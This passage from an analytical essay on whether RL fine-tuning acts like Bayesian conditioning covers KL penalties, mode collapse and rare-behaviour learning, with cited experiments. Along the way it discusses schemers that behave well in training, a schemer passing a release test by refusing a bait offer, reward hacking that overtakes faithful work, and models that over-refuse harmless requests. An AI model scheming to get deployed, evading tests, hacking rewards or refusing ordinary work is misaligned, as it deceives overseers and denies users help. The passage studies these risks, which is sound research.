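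But this holds only if the reward is the same for both. Suppose the developers add a small bonus for brevity, so that the shorthand scores 1 and plain English scores 0.9. At $\beta = 0.1$, plain English is still more likely, by 36 to 1. At $\beta = 0.01$, the shorthand is more likely, by more than 200 to 1. When probability is this concentrated, a difference in reward too small for the developers to notice can reverse large prior odds.

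GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that low values of $\beta$ often specify a target distribution that puts nearly all the probability on one kind of response. With a $\beta$ of 0.001, they say, unequal rewards leave effectively a single solution. In practice, training often fails to preserve the odds between responses even when their rewards are equal.

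### Which priors survive

Ties between motives are harder to detect than ties between responses. As with the helpful AI and the pretender, selection can't separate a reward-seeker from a schemer if they behave identically in training. The prior then determines which motive the model ends up with. Because the two may behave very differently after deployment, the prior may determine what the model does outside training even if the reward determines everything it does in training.

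That prior doesn't come only from human text. Mallen and Shlegeris list several other considerations:

- A general motive such as seeking reward might be simpler for a network to represent than a long list of special cases, which would favour reward-seekers and schemers.
- There are many possible long-term goals that could lead a model to scheme, so a crude count of possible motives favours schemers.
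- Scheming takes extra reasoning about why reward will help later, so any pressure to compute quickly favours simpler drives.
- Developers describe the motive they want, which may make it more prominent to the model and so more likely.

These considerations point in different directions, and it is hard to say how much weight each deserves.

Mallen and Shlegeris also note that stronger selection eventually overrides pretraining priors, but not some other influences on the model. Their example of a lasting influence is a schemer for which reward starts as a means and becomes an end. It may spend all of training only earning reward, so the circuits that would make it act on its real goal never get used. Those circuits may wither, leaving a model that simply seeks reward. More training can strengthen this influence, whereas the prior odds from pretraining are a fixed head start that a steady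 difference in reward will eventually overcome.

Developers add another kind of selection when they test a model and decide whether to release it. They might sincerely offer the model a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker would accept and expose itself, but a schemer would have a reason to refuse because it wants to be deployed. Testing can therefore remove some bad motives while favouring others that are better hidden.

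The paper acknowledges that its model has limits. An AI might be penalised for a trick early in training and never try a subtler version that would have earned more reward. The result would then depend on the order of events, which a prior and a total reward can't capture. The paper also suggests that advanced AI systems may one day shape their successors so deliberately that this sort of analysis no longer helps.

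### Counting the same evidence many times

In the earlier example of a judge who approves responses, the judge's approval counts once when $\beta$ is 1 and 50 times when $\beta$ is 1/50. But there is still only one verdict, so any mistake in it is also counted 50 times.

In the mathematics-forum example, three independent correct answers made it 87% likely that the user was a specialist. Someone who counted a single correct answer three times would also get 87%, though one answer supports only 43%. The calculation would still follow Bayes' rule, but the likelihood would overstate the evidence.

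Repeated training can have the same effect without a visibly small $\beta$. Some developers periodically reset the reference model, replacing the frozen copy with the current model so that the penalty starts again from zero. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows what happens if each round reaches its optimum. Every round multiplies a response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, up to rescaling, so after $k$ rounds

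$$\pi^k(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\, e^{k\,r(x)/\beta}.$$

This is the optimum for a single round with a coefficient of $\beta/k$. In the A and B example, a $\beta$ of 0.5 multiplies B's odds by only 7.4 in each round, but ten rounds have the same effect as a single round at $\beta = 0.05$. B's probability is 14% after six rounds, 55% after seven, and 99.8% after ten. This matters for methods that use such resets, including ProRL.

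The equivalence held only partly in experiments. Resets and a lower $\beta$ produced similar scores from the learned reward model, as the formula predicts, but resets produced significantly higher true reward. The formula can't explain this difference because it describes only the optimum, and the result evidently also depends on the path that training takes.

### How strongly developers concentrate probability

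According to Lambert's *Lecture 10*, the first work to apply RLHF to language models set a target divergence from the reference model and adjusted $\beta$ automatically to stay near it, raising $\beta$ if the model moved too far. Developers later switched to small fixed values of $\beta$ or, for many reasoning models, to no penalty at all.

By 2026 developers were also dropping the penalty from recipes for models that use tools. Lambert reports that GLM-5's developers removed it to speed up improvement, and that the recipes for Kimi K2 through K3 have neither a KL penalty nor a reference model. Lambert and co-workers tried a small penalty in TMax, a recipe for training agents to work in a computer terminal. It made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set $\beta$ to zero.

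*PrAg-PO* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in mathematics. A $\beta$ of 0.04, the value the open-source training library TRL originally used, delayed the collapse of training but gave substantially lower accuracy. The paper attributes the lower accuracy to the penalty keeping the model too close to its starting point.

According to the formula, a $\beta$ of 0.04 should be a very weak restraint. With a reward gap of 1, the reward could overcome prior odds of about 72 billion to 1. Training code often rescales rewards, so the comparison is rough, but the contrast is still large. This is probably because the formula describes the optimum, while a real run has limited time and can only reinforce responses it samples. A coefficient that would allow an enormous shift at the optimum may still slow a real run noticeably, so $\beta$ alone is weak evidence of how far a given model has moved.

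If $\beta$ is zero, concentration depends on how long training continues. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) analyses an idealised version of such training, in which log-probability ratios between outcomes keep diverging. When its equation is applied to A and B, B's log-odds grow at a rate of $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is B's current probability. This rate is always positive, so B's odds rise without limit. But when B's probability is one in a million, the rate is only about two in a million, so a rare response may take far longer to become common than any developer would wait.

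In practice, a model trained without a penalty doesn't necessarily keep moving away from the reference model. In a run shown by Lambert, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model trained for about a million episodes with $\beta = 0$. The reward climbed, while the divergence from the reference model rose at first and then fluctuated. Many newer recipes also limit the gap between the model in training and the slightly older copy that generated its samples. This keeps each step stable but doesn't limit the total distance from the base model, because many small steps can add up.

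### Staying close without a penalty

Reinforcement learning tends to stay near its starting point even when nothing in the objective requires it. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task, they compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning that used a pass-or-fail reward and no explicit KL penalty. They tested the resulting models on unrelated tasks. At similar performance on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning kept nearly all their earlier abilities, while supervised fine-tuning caused substantial forgetting.

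The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence from the base model to the tuned model, measured on the new task. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment, where training could run to completion, and 71% in the language models. Changes in the network's parameters or internal activity were much worse predictors.

To find out why reinforcement learning moved the models less, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods, two that used the model's own outputs and two that used outputs from elsewhere. One method in each pair also pushed down the probability of wrong answers. Both methods that used the model's own outputs kept it closer to the base model, and penalising wrong answers made little difference. This makes sense because a model that learns only from its own samples shifts gradually from what it already does, whereas outside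 examples can pull it in any direction.

The benefit of staying close to the base model seems to come from the distribution that a method reaches, rather than from anything special about reinforcement learning. In the image experiment, the team found the perfectly accurate set of answers closest to the base model and used it for supervised fine-tuning. The resulting model forgot even less than the one trained with reinforcement learning.

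Shenfeld and colleagues also proved that, under idealised conditions and with a pass-or-fail reward, this kind of training converges to the successful distribution closest to the starting model. If the network can represent every distribution, that is the base model conditioned on success, even though the objective contains no penalty. This supports the conditioning view, but the proof assumes that if the model can represent two distributions, it can also represent any mixture of them, which need not be true of a neural network. In Sinha and colleagues' analysis of a different idealised update, the more likely of two equally rewarded responses can become even more likely relative to the other.

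Even the closest successful distribution can be very far from the base model. In the A and B example, only B succeeds, so that distribution gives B all the probability and diverges from the base model by 20 bits. *RL's Razor* suggests that reinforcement learning won't move a model much further than its task requires, but some tasks may require a very large move, and the rival argument is mainly about those tasks.

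The experiments also mostly measured knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. A model could keep all of these and still become less honest. Shenfeld and colleagues say it is unknown whether the pattern holds for frontier models, which are much larger and get far more reinforcement learning.

### How a few tokens change a whole response

Studies of individual tokens seem at first to favour the reassuring view. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the next-token probabilities of two versions of Qwen2.5-32B trained with reinforcement learning against those of the base model, at every position in text the trained versions had generated. The probabilities had barely changed at more than 98% of positions for the version trained with SimpleRL, a fairly conservative recipe, and at over 83% for the version trained with DAPO, which drops the KL penalty and allows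 larger increases in the probability of unlikely tokens. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model changed a noticeably larger share of positions.

Where the probabilities did change, training mostly promoted tokens that were already likely under the base model. At these positions, more than 80% of the DAPO version's top choices were among the base model's top three, and only about 5% had a base-model probability below 1%. The changes were most common near the start of a response, which often determines its general approach, and became somewhat more common again near the end.

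But those few positions accounted for nearly all the improvement. The team had the trained models generate responses, but substituted the base model's tokens where the two models' predictions differed strongly. With SimpleRL, replacing about 29 tokens per response reduced accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition from 25.5% to under 8.3%, about the same as the base model. With DAPO, 173 replacements reduced it from 44.8% to under 8.5%. Most of the substituted tokens looked reasonable, and many meant much the same as the ones they replaced.

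In the other direction, inserting about 38 tokens from the SimpleRL version into each response raised the base model's accuracy from 8% to more than 25%. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' earlier experiment, in which changing about 4% of tokens recovered most of the gain from training. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of insertions, so the improvement didn't depend on one decisive token.

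A small average change per token can still transform whole responses because the changes multiply. Taking logarithms, they add up over the length of the response:

$$\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})}{\pi_0(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})}.$$

Suppose a response of 1,000 tokens contains 20 points at which the base model chooses the necessary token half the time, and the model is certain of every other token. The base model then produces the whole response with probability $(1/2)^{20}$, or about one in a million. If training makes the model choose correctly at all 20 points, the response becomes certain. Training has left 98% of positions unchanged and promoted only tokens that were already likely. The divergence from the base model averages about 0.014 nats (natural-logarithm units) per token, yet training has overcome prior odds of about a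 million to one against the response.

Sparse token-level changes are therefore compatible with both sides of the argument. They suggest that training reuses the base model's word choices and most of its local patterns, but the base model may still have been very unlikely to combine those choices the way the trained model does.

A change early in a reply can also change the rest of it. Suppose a model begins its reply to a dangerous request with "Sure" 1% of the time and "Sorry" 99% of the time, and further training reverses those probabilities without changing how the model continues from either opening. Averaged over a 500-token reply, the divergence from the original model is only 0.009 nats per token. But if the model complies after "Sure" and refuses after "Sorry", it has gone from refusing 99% of the time to complying 99% of the time.

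## What loss of diversity shows about conditioning

Reinforcement learning often makes a model's responses less varied. In the extreme case, known as mode collapse, the model gives one or a few responses almost every time, although others are equally good. Conditioning reduces variety too, so a narrow range of responses doesn't show whether the tuned model is the base model conditioned on something.

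### Why low entropy isn't enough

Suppose a base model answers a question in one of three ways. Answers A and B are correct and have probabilities of 45% and 5%. Answer C is wrong and has a probability of 50%. Conditioning on correctness removes C and leaves A at 90% and B at 10%, so the entropy falls from 1.23 bits to 0.47. A model that gave A 10% of the time and B 90% would have the same entropy, but it couldn't be the base model conditioned on correctness.

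Other measures of diversity have the same weakness, and they don't always agree. When GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts with GRPO, a measure based on short word sequences rose from 0.41 to 0.50, while one based on meaning fell from 0.22 to 0.19. The number of distinct kinds of answer in ten samples hardly changed.

A more precise test compares responses with the same reward. The optimum of KL-regularised reinforcement learning preserves the base model's odds between them, so A and B should stay at 9 to 1 whatever the value of β.

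GX-Chen and colleagues use a stricter standard of diversity, which requires every high-reward response to have a high probability. A model that keeps lopsided odds already fails that standard, which is part of what they mean when they say this kind of training is designed to collapse. Under the conditioning view, however, a model succeeds if it keeps the base model's lopsided odds.

### How training changes the odds

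Without a KL penalty, the outcome depends on how training moves through the possible distributions. Policy gradient methods adjust a model in the direction that raises its average reward fastest, and this direction depends on how one measures the size of an adjustment. Natural policy gradient measures it by how much the model's distribution changes. In an idealised version, the model can adjust every response separately and training averages over all possible samples. Each response's log-probability then grows at a rate equal to its advantage, which is its reward minus the current average reward $\bar r_t$:

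$$\frac{d}{dt}\log \pi_t(x) = r(x) - \bar r_t.$$

The average is the same for every response, so it cancels when we compare two of them. The log-odds of A against B change at a rate of $r(A) - r(B)$, which is zero. Adding up the growth over a training time $t$ gives

$$\pi_t(x) = \frac{\pi_0(x)\,e^{t\,r(x)}}{Z_t}.$$

This is the KL-regularised optimum with β = $1/t$. Longer training makes the model more accurate, but the ratio of A to B stays at 9 to 1. Maximising reward with no KL penalty can therefore produce an exact Bayesian posterior at every point in training.

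Ordinary policy gradient measures an adjustment by how much the parameters change. In the idealised version, the parameters are the scores that the softmax turns into probabilities. Sinha and colleagues prove that the log-odds then follow

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_A}{p_B} = p_A a_A - p_B a_B,$$

where $a_A$ and $a_B$ are the advantages of the two responses. Their abstract describes log-odds that change in proportion to the difference in reward, but that is the rule for natural policy gradient, and it would leave A and B alone. In their theorem, each response's current probability multiplies its own update.

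With equal rewards, the two advantages are the same, so the log-odds of A over B grow in proportion to $p_A - p_B$. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones earn 0, the average reward in the example starts at 0.5, so the advantage of a correct answer starts at 0.5 too. The log-odds start growing at a rate of 0.5 × (0.45 − 0.05) = 0.2. A's lead over B grows only because A was more likely to begin with. Solving the equations for this example gives the following odds.

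| Correct answers | A to B, natural policy gradient | A to B, ordinary policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (start) | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 25 to 1 |
| 99% | 9 to 1 | 80 to 1 |
| 99.9% | 9 to 1 | 252 to 1 |

The drift slows as wrong answers become rare, because the advantage of a correct answer shrinks toward zero, but it never stops. The drift is also larger for harder problems. If A and B started at 9% and 1%, the odds of A over B would reach 238 to 1 by the time 99% of answers were correct.

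### Sampling noise and limited networks

Real training works from a limited number of samples, which adds noise. If B makes up 10% of correct answers, a batch with 16 correct answers has a 19% chance of containing no B, and training on that batch reinforces only A. In a simplified version of training, the shares of A and B in each batch become the model's shares for the next batch. B's average share over many runs stays at 10%, but every run eventually loses one of the answers. A takes over in 90% of runs and B in the other 10%.

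Noise also matters when two answers start out equally likely. They would stay equally likely under the equation for ordinary policy gradient, but Sinha and colleagues point out that random variation soon makes one more likely than the other, and training then amplifies the difference.

Repeating the same training run many times could partly separate the two effects, because noise alone leaves each answer's average share unchanged, while ordinary policy gradient tends to favour the likelier answer each time. A KL penalty counteracts both effects by making a response less rewarding as it becomes more common relative to the base model. But this correction is proportional to β, and many developers set β close to zero or drop the penalty.

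The penalised objective can itself give a collapsed model the higher score if the network can't represent the ideal distribution. Dymetman compares two imperfect candidates for a task with five possible outputs, three of them correct. One candidate is correct 93% of the time and keeps the base model's odds among the correct outputs. The other is correct 98% of the time but gives a single output 88% of the time. When β is below about 0.064, the second candidate scores higher on the objective because its extra accuracy outweighs its larger penalty.

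Researchers disagree about how much this explains. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, attribute the loss of diversity to the direction of the KL divergence that reinforcement learning implicitly minimises. That direction penalises a model heavily for producing responses outside the target distribution but much less for leaving out some responses inside it. They instead trained a model toward an explicit target, the base model with its wrong answers filtered out, using divergences that let them choose how much weight to give variety. Their method beat all earlier ones on coverage in a test of theorem proving in the formal language Lean.

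GX-Chen and colleagues, by contrast, argue that the direction matters mainly when the model is too restricted to match its target. They think language models are flexible enough to do so, and that the problem is usually a narrow target. A narrow target may explain much of the lost diversity, but it can't explain a change in the odds between equally rewarded responses, because the target preserves those odds.

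### Evidence from trained models

GX-Chen and colleagues came close to running the equal-reward test. They asked Qwen2.5-3B to choose 1 or 2 at random, and gave a reward of 1 for either number in the right format and 0 for anything else. They repeated the training with various random seeds and values of β. In all but one run, the model ended up giving only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the base model already favoured.

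If the base model's preference for 1 had been strong enough, the optimum would also consist almost entirely of 1s. But such a preference can't explain the runs that settled on 2, because when two answers are equally rewarded, the optimum never gives more probability to the one that was less likely under the base model. The results look more like a mixture of noise and amplification.

The same team then gave correct but less likely answers a bonus. In the A and B example, B's bonus would be β times the natural logarithm of 9, just enough to offset A's higher probability under the base model. Many runs then produced 1 and 2 about equally often. These models were more diverse but no closer to the base model conditioned on correctness, because the bonus is designed to remove the base model's odds.

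Most developers don't disclose their models' pretraining data, so it is hard to tell where a dominant style came from. For *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) therefore pretrained their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on known mixtures of mathematical text. The mixtures included up to three sets of worked solutions in recognisable formats. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 contained solutions written as code, each in a different style, and OpenMathInstruct2 contained solutions in ordinary language. The team then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to grade-school problems.

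During the first pass through the problems, the smaller models typically converged on one format and almost stopped using the others. One model began with 62% of its responses in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, yet ended up using TinyGSM. In another model, raising the KL coefficient from 0.001 to 0.01 preserved some ordinary-language solutions, with about the same accuracy on a single attempt.

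Some formats led to correct answers more often than others, so this is not a clean test of what happens when rewards are equal. In most runs, the winning format was the one with which the model had been most accurate before reinforcement learning, as we would expect from conditioning on correctness. The size of the change is harder to explain. TinyGSM started with a share of 28%, against 62% for the other format. Conditioning on correctness would produce odds of 99 to 1 in its favour only if its solutions were more than 200 times as likely to be correct. This calculation is rough because accuracy varies from problem to problem.

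In another run, Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in the pretraining data, which left the initial mix of formats much the same. TinyGSM solutions were still more accurate at the start, so conditioning on correctness should have increased their share. Instead, the model switched almost entirely to the OpenMathInstruct1 format, and its overall accuracy fell.

Rewards are closer to equal when outputs differ only in a small stylistic detail. One model, pretrained only on TinyGSM, at first mixed two kinds of quotation mark around the descriptions in its code. The choice doesn't affect what the program calculates, but the model settled on one kind during reinforcement learning.

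Standard training can also reduce variety across problems. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the usual objective, the average pass rate, with the average logarithm of the pass rate. Using the logarithm divides each problem's update by its pass rate, so training focuses on hard problems. A problem the model solves 1% of the time gets about 100 times the weight of one it nearly always solves. GRPO instead gives the same weight to problems with pass rates of 1% and 99%.

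Under GRPO and the related method RLOO, the pass rates of individual problems moved toward 0 or 1, while maximum likelihood training kept them much more spread out. On Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, maximum likelihood training also improved pass@k over the base model in seven of eight comparisons, whereas GRPO's results got worse at large k.

Strong conditioning on correctness would push pass rates toward 1 and never lower them, because the KL-regularised optimum multiplies the odds of passing by $e^{1/\beta}$ on every problem. Some of the problems with pass rates near 0 probably started there, but the earlier experiments by Yue and colleagues also found that models could no longer reach some solutions that they once could.

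However, maximum likelihood training doesn't solve the equal-reward problem. On any single problem, its update points in the same direction as the ordinary update and differs only in size. In the idealised example, the odds of A against B would still reach 80 to 1 by the time 99% of answers were correct. The method's advantage comes from how it divides training among problems.

### Two interpretations of mode collapse

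Hubinger and colleagues consider mode collapse a real departure from the Bayesian limit, and a hint that models trained with reinforcement learning may depart from it in other, more worrying ways. Their example is a model that learns to avoid harm by refusing, and then refuses harmless requests too.

Hubinger and colleagues are less worried about the collapse itself. Pretraining penalises a model more for giving too little probability to things people write than for spreading some probability over things nobody would write. Training for human approval has roughly the opposite bias, since it discourages outputs that people would find implausible without ensuring that the model covers everything people might say. Hubinger and colleagues think that losing the implausible outputs could make a model safer if developers want it to predict humans.

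A less comfortable interpretation is that optimisation has replaced inference. Korbak and colleagues distinguish a generative model, which should represent a whole range of possible outputs, from a policy, which only has to choose the best action. Maximising reward alone does not require a policy to preserve good alternatives. Korbak and colleagues also point out that without the full distribution, developers lose a way to measure how uncertain a model is. A collapsed model may sound certain even when its base model spread probability over several answers.

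In *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, Alex Turner and Michael Einhorn argue that standard reinforcement learning methods can keep updating a model indefinitely on the same kind of reward. Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 for completing "We had a" with "wedding" and 0.5 for "party". Standard training keeps raising the probability of "wedding". Their variant, meant to behave more like inference, stops once it has added a fixed amount, set by each word's reward, to that word's initial score. A model that started at 50% for each word ends at about 62% and 38%, which is the Bayesian posterior with β equal to 1.

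In a small neural network that played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the variant avoided collapse but was less predictable. Its results varied between trials and may have been drifting toward random play. Turner also came to think that RLHF was less responsible for mode collapse in language models than he had first believed. Supervised fine-tuning may already have reduced a model's variety before reinforcement learning starts, so a fair equal-reward test should compare the tuned model with the one reinforcement learning started from.

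Collapse is evidence against the conditioning view only when training eliminates outputs that scored just as well as the ones it kept. A commenter objected that collapse is sometimes what we want, for instance when a model must choose between saving a life and committing murder. Those two actions would have very different rewards, so a strong Bayesian update would also nearly eliminate the murder.

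The experiments show that the tuned models were often not the posterior for the reward their developers used. This failure doesn't show that the model has become an agent that pursues reward. Natural policy gradient maximises reward and still preserves the odds, and a limited network can collapse even when it does variational inference as well as its capacity allows.

This weakens the idea that the prior reliably settles ties. In the earlier example, a helpful AI was ten times as likely as a pretender that earned the same approval, and exact conditioning would keep those odds. If characters behave like the responses in these experiments, ordinary policy gradient would usually increase the helpful AI's lead, but sampling noise could occasionally make the pretender dominant instead. A developer who trains only one model would have no other runs to compare it with.

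## How the prior decides what the reward can reinforce

In the earlier A and B example, B starts with a probability of one in a million, and the formula for the optimum still gives it 99.8% when β is 0.05. But a real run learns only from the responses it samples, and one that samples 100,000 has about a 10% chance of producing B even once. If B never appears, the training code never scores it, so its high reward has no effect on training.

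Training on a model's own output can reinforce only behaviour the model produces, and at the start of training the prior determines what it produces. Anyone who thinks the reward decides how a model behaves therefore has to explain how training finds the rewarded behaviour.

GRPO and similar methods sample a group of responses to the same prompt and compare each reward with the group's average. If every response fails or every one succeeds, the rewards are all equal and the group provides no reward signal. To be reinforced, a rare behaviour therefore has to appear and succeed in a group where another response fails.

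### The key-and-hammer world

In an ordinary language model, nobody knows exactly how strong the prior is or what the ideal response to ambiguous evidence would be. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, built a puzzle world in which they could calculate both.

A player has to get past an obstacle, such as a locked chest, and has two tools. The key is the default. On a normal chest it works 80% of the time and the hammer does nothing. A few chests have changed, and on those the key never works and the hammer does. Every failed attempt produces the same message, so a player whose key fails can't tell bad luck from a changed chest. If a share $\nu$ of chests have changed, the probability that this is one of them after $k$ failures is

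$$\pi(k) = \frac{\nu}{\nu + (1-\nu)\,0.2^k}.$$

With $\nu$ at 5%, the probability $\pi$ is 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. On the last attempt allowed, the hammer works with probability $\pi$ and the key with probability $0.8(1-\pi)$, so the hammer is better once $\pi$ passes 44%. An ideal player tries the key twice and then switches to the hammer.

The team wrote 9 million games of this kind, covering 39 pairs of obstacle and default tool, and trained small models on them from scratch. A scripted player played all the games, switching to the hammer with a probability equal to its belief that the chest had changed. The team then trained the models with GRPO, with no KL penalty and a reward of 1 for escaping within a step limit.

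The table gives the probability of choosing the hammer over the key. The last column is a rough calculation of what that probability would be if the base model were conditioned on winning and had only one attempt left.

| Chests that change | Failures so far | Ideal belief | Base model | After RL | Base model conditioned on winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 21% | 22% | 10% | 8% |
| 5% | 2 | 57% | 56% | 77% | 68% |
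| 30% | 1 | 68% | 67% | 84% | 84% |

The base models hedged almost exactly as the scripted player did. This supports one part of the conditioning view, that pretraining can produce a predictor whose probabilities track the evidence. Reinforcement learning then moved each decision toward the better choice, even when that meant abandoning the familiar tool. Since the key wins most games, one might have expected training to make the models stick with it more.

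The trained models' choices are fairly close to those of the base model conditioned on winning. But the objective doesn't keep them close, because it has no penalty for moving away from the base model and is highest when a model chooses the better tool every time. The trained models' probabilities also no longer match the chance that the chest has changed, so the models are no longer good predictors of the games they learned from. On new problems, training closed 74% to 95% of the reward gap between the base models and the best possible player.

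### When the right action is rare

Choosing the hammer was never unusual in those games, so the team added games from a second scripted player that keeps using the key until it has failed four times, when switching is too late to help. By varying each player's share of the games, they made the timely switch as frequent as one in 23 decisions after two failures and as rare as one in 23,000. They tested seven levels of rarity, with 30 training runs at each.

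When the switch appeared most often, 21 of the 30 runs learned to switch. When it appeared in at most one in 232 decisions, none of the 90 runs did. Training also cut the small probability that the base models had given the hammer by between a quarter and a half.

That fall is evidence against treating training as conditioning. After two failures the hammer wins 57% of the time and the key 35%, so conditioning on a win would multiply the hammer's odds relative to the key by about 1.6, however rare the hammer was, but in these runs the odds fell. The prior mattered more than Bayes' rule allows because the key succeeded often during training, while the hammer was almost never used in time.

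Learning was also nearly all or nothing. Of the 210 runs, 138 learned to switch tools on none of the nine obstacles, 53 on all nine, and only 19 on some. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on a particular obstacle during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. Training had reinforced a general skill of trying the other tool when the default fails, and the model applied it to that obstacle too.

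The theorem about the optimum treats each prompt separately, so it doesn't predict this. The conditioning hypothesis does in a way, because each pretraining game had a single player, and a predictor that took early switching as evidence of the first player would expect early switching on every obstacle. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that all the obstacles share one mechanism in the network, but they haven't looked inside the models to check.

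### Counting successful groups

Of two runs with identical settings, one could learn to switch and the other fail to. The odds of learning could be predicted before training from the base model, using the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switches in time and wins. The earlier formula for seeing a rare response at least once gives each group's chance of containing such an attempt, and the expected number is the sum of these chances over all the groups in a run. When it was about 10, one run in ten learned to switch. At 35, half did, and at 80, nine in ten did.

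The number of groups matters more than the number of attempts because a second winning attempt in the same group adds little. If 5% of chests have changed and the model switches and wins in 1% of its attempts on those, we expect about 51 such wins in a run of 102,400 attempts, however the attempts are grouped. With groups of 4, those wins are spread over about 50 groups. With groups of 256, only 20 groups involve a changed chest, and about 18 of those contain a win. In the experiment, with the same number of attempts, 9 of 10 runs learned to switch with groups of 4, and 1 of 10 did with groups of 256.

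Every run had failed when the switch occurred in one in 232 decisions, but many runs succeeded with more training. The team gave 20 new runs four or eight times the original training budget, and 15 learned to switch, almost exactly the number predicted. Showing the same 400 problems eight times each, instead of once, raised the number of successful runs from 1 in 10 to all 10. When the team continued training 30 runs that had failed, 21 learned to switch.

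So training could overcome the prior here, but it took much more training to do so. For a switch ten times rarer still, the calculated budget for even odds is about 40 times the original. In the formula for the optimum, making B a million times rarer only halved the β it needed. But when training has to find a behaviour by sampling, the number of attempts grows roughly in proportion to the behaviour's rarity, so one a million times rarer needs about a million times as many. This is the main reason the prior can matter far more in practice than in the formula.

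The count remained the best predictor across changes in learning rate, optimiser, GRPO variant and model size, although the threshold moved. A KL penalty with β = 1, far above what developers normally use, raised the number of successful groups needed by only about half. But the largest model had 85 million parameters, and the threshold of 35 is specific to this world and training recipe. The team wanted to repeat the test on OLMo-3-7B, an open model with ordinary pretraining, but the model couldn't play whole games reliably enough to train.

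### How an early strategy delays a better one

A behaviour can also become less likely after the model has found it, if another behaviour works well enough. Geodesic, an AI safety research organisation in Cambridge, England, published a toy model of this in 2026. In the toy model, an AI has three strategies. It can fail, for a reward of 0. It can do the task faithfully, which works on 80% of tasks, for an average reward of 0.8. Or it can use a hack that earns a reward of 1 every time without doing the task.

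The model uses ordinary policy gradient, so it follows the rule proved by Sinha and colleagues, which multiplies each strategy's advantage by its current probability. Suppose the AI starts out failing 90% of the time, working faithfully 9% and hacking 1%. The average reward is 0.082, so the advantages are 0.918 for hacking and 0.718 for faithful work. Multiplying by the probabilities gives 0.009 for hacking and 0.065 for faithful work. Faithful work is reinforced more, although its reward is lower, because the AI does it nine times as often.

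The lead doesn't last. Once the AI hardly ever fails, the average reward is close to 0.8, which hacking beats and faithful work no longer does. If $h$ is the share of responses that hack, the log-odds of hacking now rise at a rate of $0.4\,h(1-h)$. This rate is always positive, so in this model hacking eventually takes over. How long that takes depends heavily on the starting value of $h$. Hacking needs about nine times as long to reach half of all responses from 0.1% as from 1%. Under natural policy gradient, which reproduces the Bayesian formula, it would need only 1.5 times as long.

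A developer who stops training in the meantime gets a faithful model, but further training produces one that hacks. Geodesic also simulated training with small batches, where chance matters more. After the same number of steps from the same starting point, some runs had settled on faithful work and others on hacking. Even starting points that looked safe on average carried some risk that the model would find the hack early by chance and learn it.

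Geodesic then applied the model to motives. An aligned motive and a misaligned one succeed equally often in training, but the misaligned one fails elsewhere. The motive that is more common at the start becomes steadily more dominant, as with the equally correct answers in the earlier example. The training curves look identical whichever motive dominates.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, proved both results for an idealised mixture of fixed behaviours. Behaviours that earn less than the maximum reward vanish, and any initial gap between those that tie for the maximum keeps growing. They also built a similar mixture in a real model by fine-tuning Gemma 3 1B to respond to multiple-choice questions as one of two characters, each about half the time. Alice answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled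 B, and Bob does the reverse.

The team then rewarded correct answers to the A questions. The model answered as Alice almost every time, and its accuracy on the B questions fell from 40% to zero, although the two kinds of question differed only in their label. The reward didn't depend on the B questions, so a character who answered both kinds would have received as much reward as Alice. But the fine-tuning had supplied only Alice and one other character, so training selected between them. The characters are artificial, and the team doesn't expect natural failures to look much like this.

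### Rare reward-seeking in varied training

Geodesic's model has a single task. Commercial training uses many, and a behaviour that is rare on each of them may still get enough reinforcement if the updates add up. The forum post *Physics of RL* (2026) explores this for reward-seeking, in which a model habitually reasons about how to obtain reward and acts on that reasoning. On any one task, let $p$ be the probability that the model reasons this way, $a$ its average reward when it does, and $b$ its average reward when it relies on skills specific to the task. The expected reward is

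$$J = p\,a + (1-p)\,b.$$

Training raises $p$, the probability of reward-seeking, in proportion to $p(1-p)(a-b)$, where $a$ is the average reward from reward-seeking and $b$ is the average reward from the local skill. When reward-seeking is rare, this increase is tiny, however useful reward-seeking might be. But the local skill improves in proportion to how often the model uses it, which is nearly always. If $b$ reaches $a$ before reward-seeking becomes common, training no longer favors reward-seeking, and it stays rare.

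For example, if $p$ = 0.1%, $a$ = 0.6 and $b$ = 0.3, the push on reward-seeking is 0.0003 and the push on the local skill is 0.21, about 700 times as strong. But if the model trains on 1,000 such tasks at once, and reward-seeking carries over fully from one task to another while the local skills don't carry over at all, the combined push on reward-seeking is 0.3, similar in size to the 0.21 on each local skill.

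The post defines the critical diversity as the number of tasks at which reward-seeking wins. The critical diversity rises as the prior probability falls, following a roughly straight line on a log-log plot. A rarer pattern therefore needs more varied training, but in this model enough variety will usually make it win. Simulations in which the tasks differed from one another gave similar results.

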